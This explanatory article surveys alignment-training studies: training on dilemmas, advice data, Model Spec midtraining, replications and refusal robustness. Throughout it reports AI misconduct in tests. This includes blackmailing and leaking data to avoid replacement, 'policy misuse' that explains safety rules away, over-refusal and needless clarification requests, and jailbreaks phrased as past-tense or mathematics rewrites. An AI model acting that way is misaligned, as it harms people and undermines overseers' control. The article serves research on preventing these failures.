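Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like the ones in the tests. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of these dilemmas and kept about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these responses reduced the model's misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%.

For another version of the dataset, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model was writing its responses. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and oppose deception. The researchers deleted the instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. The assistant behaved well in both versions, but in this one it discussed its values and obligations more, in the visible response rather than a separate reasoning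 trace. Training on these responses cut the misconduct rate to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions". Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because they got similar results after cutting several of the datasets to 8,000 examples each. But the instructions may have improved the actions too. In one printed example, an assistant facing an unfair performance comparison refuses to falsify the data, then plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels. A model trained on such responses could learn a good alternative to misconduct as well as a reason to avoid it.

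### The risk of training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues call training on close copies of a test risky because it can stop a model from failing the test without fixing the underlying fault. They found that training on the dilemmas lowered the misconduct rate but didn't improve results on a held-out automated assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour that the dilemmas didn't cover.

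Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways, so the held-out assessment is better evidence of the risk. Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, because it was trained on similar dilemmas.

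They do consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. Much retraining on red-team data is of this kind. But it is hard to know in advance whether a fault is narrow. If a model answers harmful questions when they are phrased in the past tense, its developer could treat this as a single jailbreak or as a sign that the model relies too much on wording.

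### Advice to people facing dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues' best dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Attackers are moving faster than staff can authorise a response, but an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

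To produce these examples, Claude started from a section of Anthropic's constitution for its models, wrote a scenario to test the principles in that section, and drafted the user's message, which it then reviewed and improved. Next, it answered the message under instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude read the whole exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better.

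The table shows approximate results for Sonnet 4.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with discussion of values | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well on the three tests as training on a test-like dataset 28 times its size. It also produced the best overall result on the held-out assessment, so the model is unlikely to have learned only to pass those tests.

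Leaving out the step that improved the users' messages raised the misconduct rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting of the answers raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no training. The original answers probably contained explanations too, since Claude wrote them under instructions to follow the constitution, and advice about a dilemma nearly always includes some explanation. So explanations alone may do little, and their quality seems to matter a great deal. But the rewriting could also have improved the advice itself. Training a model on the same rewritten advice with the explanations cut out would separate the two effects.

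Variety in the training data also seems to help. Kutasov and colleagues saw a small gain when they added unused tools and varied system prompts but no explanations.

Researchers also trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, written as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts. The largest of these datasets cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, so they may have learned part of the constitution as facts about someone else.

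### One set of cheese preferences, two values

Documents could also help a model draw the right lesson from ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In it, the model trains on documents that discuss its Model Spec, a written description of how its developer wants it to behave. Li was an Anthropic fellow, and several of the other researchers work at the company.

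In the simplest experiment, two specs recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. One spec favoured affordable things, and the other favoured American things. Separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on documents about the specs, one for each spec, and then fine-tuned on identical chats about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

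A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let $D$ be the cheese chats, $A$ the hypothesis that the preferences come from valuing affordability, and $M$ the hypothesis that they come from valuing America. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(M\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid M)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(M)}$$

Both values predict the same chats, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the chats give no evidence for one value over the other. The documents change the second fraction. Similarly, documents about why spoilers matter might lead the bookshop's assistant to learn the intent rule from examples that fit the cue rule almost as well.

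The calculation also suggests a weakness, because a few chats that favour $M$ could outweigh the documents. Something similar happened when Baines and colleagues trained models to choose ships.

### Misconduct after training on a spec

Li and colleagues then tried the method on misconduct. In their tests, a model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges with no tools.

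The comparison method was deliberative alignment, which trains a model on reasoning traces that apply a written policy. Li and colleagues used only its supervised stage. The table gives the misconduct rates they measured and the rates Baines and colleagues found when they retested the released models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, retested |
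|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Deliberative alignment | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The documents greatly reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5 but only slightly in Qwen3, where deliberative alignment had already removed most of it.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach similar results, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. With 80,000 examples that included reasoning traces, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had close to zero misconduct, so a harder test might still show a difference. If it didn't, the documents would reduce the number of examples needed but wouldn't teach anything that examples can't. The reasoning traces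 also contained reasons, so this result doesn't show that examples without traces would catch up.

### Rules, more rules and explained rules

A spec can list rules, on the theory that clear instructions leave less room for error, or explain the values behind them, so that the model can work out what to do when no rule applies. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for each rule, and the third matched the second's length with more detailed rules instead of explanations.

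Both longer specs led to less misconduct than the bare rules did. In Li and colleagues' results, the clearest advantage of explanations was in reducing "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The bookshop assistant would do this if it argued that a question about a party costume isn't a question about the ending. The table shows how often policy misuse appeared in the models' reasoning.

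| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Because the two longer specs were the same length, extra text alone can't explain the gap between them. The gap is large for Qwen2.5 but only two percentage points for Qwen3. It also reflects what the models wrote, and a model can write better reasons without acting on them.

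### Replications outside Anthropic

Baines and colleagues, who work outside Anthropic, retested the released models and also trained their own version of Qwen2.5. Their version had a misconduct rate of 6% with the spec documents and 44% without them, so the main misconduct result holds up.

The documents' protection was less robust to conflicting examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that went against the spec, misconduct in Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%. The documents still helped, since misconduct reached 65% without them under the same replacements. But when 20% of the answers were replaced, the model with the documents returned to its original rate of 67%. Qwen3 got worse more slowly, returning to its original rate only at 80%.

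The cheese experiment replicated less well. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American without any cheese chats, and the chats might have some effect without the documents. Baines and colleagues therefore calculated how much the combination added beyond the two separate effects. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, this is

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

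Suppose a model prefers the affordable option 40% of the time without training on the documents or the chats, 50% with the documents alone, 45% with the chats alone and 70% with both. Then $I = 70-45-50+40 = 15$ points.

They measured this for both values in six models. The combination had a clear extra effect in six of the twelve cases, a marginal one in another, and none distinguishable from zero in the other five. In their Llama model, it added 16 points for American values and nothing detectable for affordability. Each result comes from a single training run, while Li and colleagues averaged over four, but the effect is evidently small and hard to predict.

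In Baines and colleagues' experiments with ships, some of the documents' benefit apparently came from demonstrations inside them, which raises a more basic doubt about what the documents teach. Many of the documents contained worked cases of a dispatcher applying the charter. When the researchers replaced these cases with general descriptions of the practice for the two clauses missing from the fine-tuning examples, the documents helped less with those clauses in both models tested.

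The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a Gemma model, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. Versions of the model that wrote reasoning traces sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the most profitable ship.

A team at Google DeepMind adapted both approaches to Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on answers to users who needed difficult advice, much as Kutasov and colleagues had done, and tested it in four kinds of situation unlike the training data. In one, the model plays a therapist whose client tries to get it to endorse delusions. Training on the advice improved behaviour on all four tests, though only mildly on some, and training on documents about Gemini's good traits helped on most of them.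 These gains are good evidence that the advice data works outside Anthropic, but weaker evidence that the explanations matter, because the team didn't train a version on the same advice without them.

The team also found that its first models trained on documents could describe the desired traits before they reliably showed them. Examples of good judgement could also teach a bad habit. In an early dataset, the model asked for clarification whenever a request was unclear, and this was sensible in every example. After training, it asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

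OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports mostly negative results for a related method. OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 230,000 documents that show fictional AIs choosing good actions and give their reasons. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose bad actions, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training. The documents had the expected effects on questions close to their scenarios. On tests of agents, the three models had about the same average results, and on one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

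These documents weren't about a spec for the model itself, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues found that documents had much less effect without fine-tuning on good examples. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence against their method of combining the two, but it conflicts with the hope that reading about well-behaved AIs is enough.

Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, which may explain some of these differences. Their documents failed to stop a model from becoming misaligned after it learned to cheat. But when they trained a model on documents that linked cheating with particular ethical views, it adopted those views after learning to cheat. A link between cream cheese and affordability would be new to most models, but safety training might already have firmly linked alarming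 words with refusal.

### From dilemmas to refusals

Nearly all of these tests measure what a model does in a dilemma. A model could decline to blackmail an engineer and still answer a harmful question phrased in the past tense. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited range of failures and don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

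Studies of refusals have found mixed results. In Kim and Kim's study, explanations reduced over-refusal but made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues found that written critiques protected a model against unfamiliar attacks far better than verdicts alone.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) is the closest test of whether reasons make refusals sturdier. Roger works at Anthropic, so this isn't an independent test either. The team trained gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. One constitution gave no reasons. Another said the model must follow the rules because its constitution assigns them. The third derived the other four rules from a duty to support America.

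In a test by Khursheed and colleagues, the original gpt-oss-20b refused every plainly worded harmful request but gave harmful answers to 8% of the same requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Training on the constitutions reduced this figure. The researchers then trained both the original model and the constitution-trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers to the rewritten requests. After 60 steps, the original model answered 82% of them harmfully, compared with 60% for the constitution-trained models. After 120 steps, the two rates were about the same.

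The reasons in the constitutions made little difference to any of this. A model trained without the rule against harm also resisted for about as long as the others, so the delay didn't depend on that rule.

The reasoning traces did differ. The models trained on constitutions argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. Learning the rules seems to have made the models more likely to explain them away. The model whose constitution gave reasons made such arguments about as often as the other models trained on constitutions, although Li and colleagues had found that reasons reduce this kind of excuse.

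The two results don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues never rewarded their models for breaking the rules, while Khursheed and colleagues did so at every step. All three of Khursheed and colleagues' models also trained on traces that considered the constitution, so even the model given rules without reasons had practised reasoning about them. The reason they tested also had little to do with harm. The constitution told the model not to help people cause harm, on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. A model that accepted this would have a reason to protect America's reputation, but not to consider the person the small weapon might injure.
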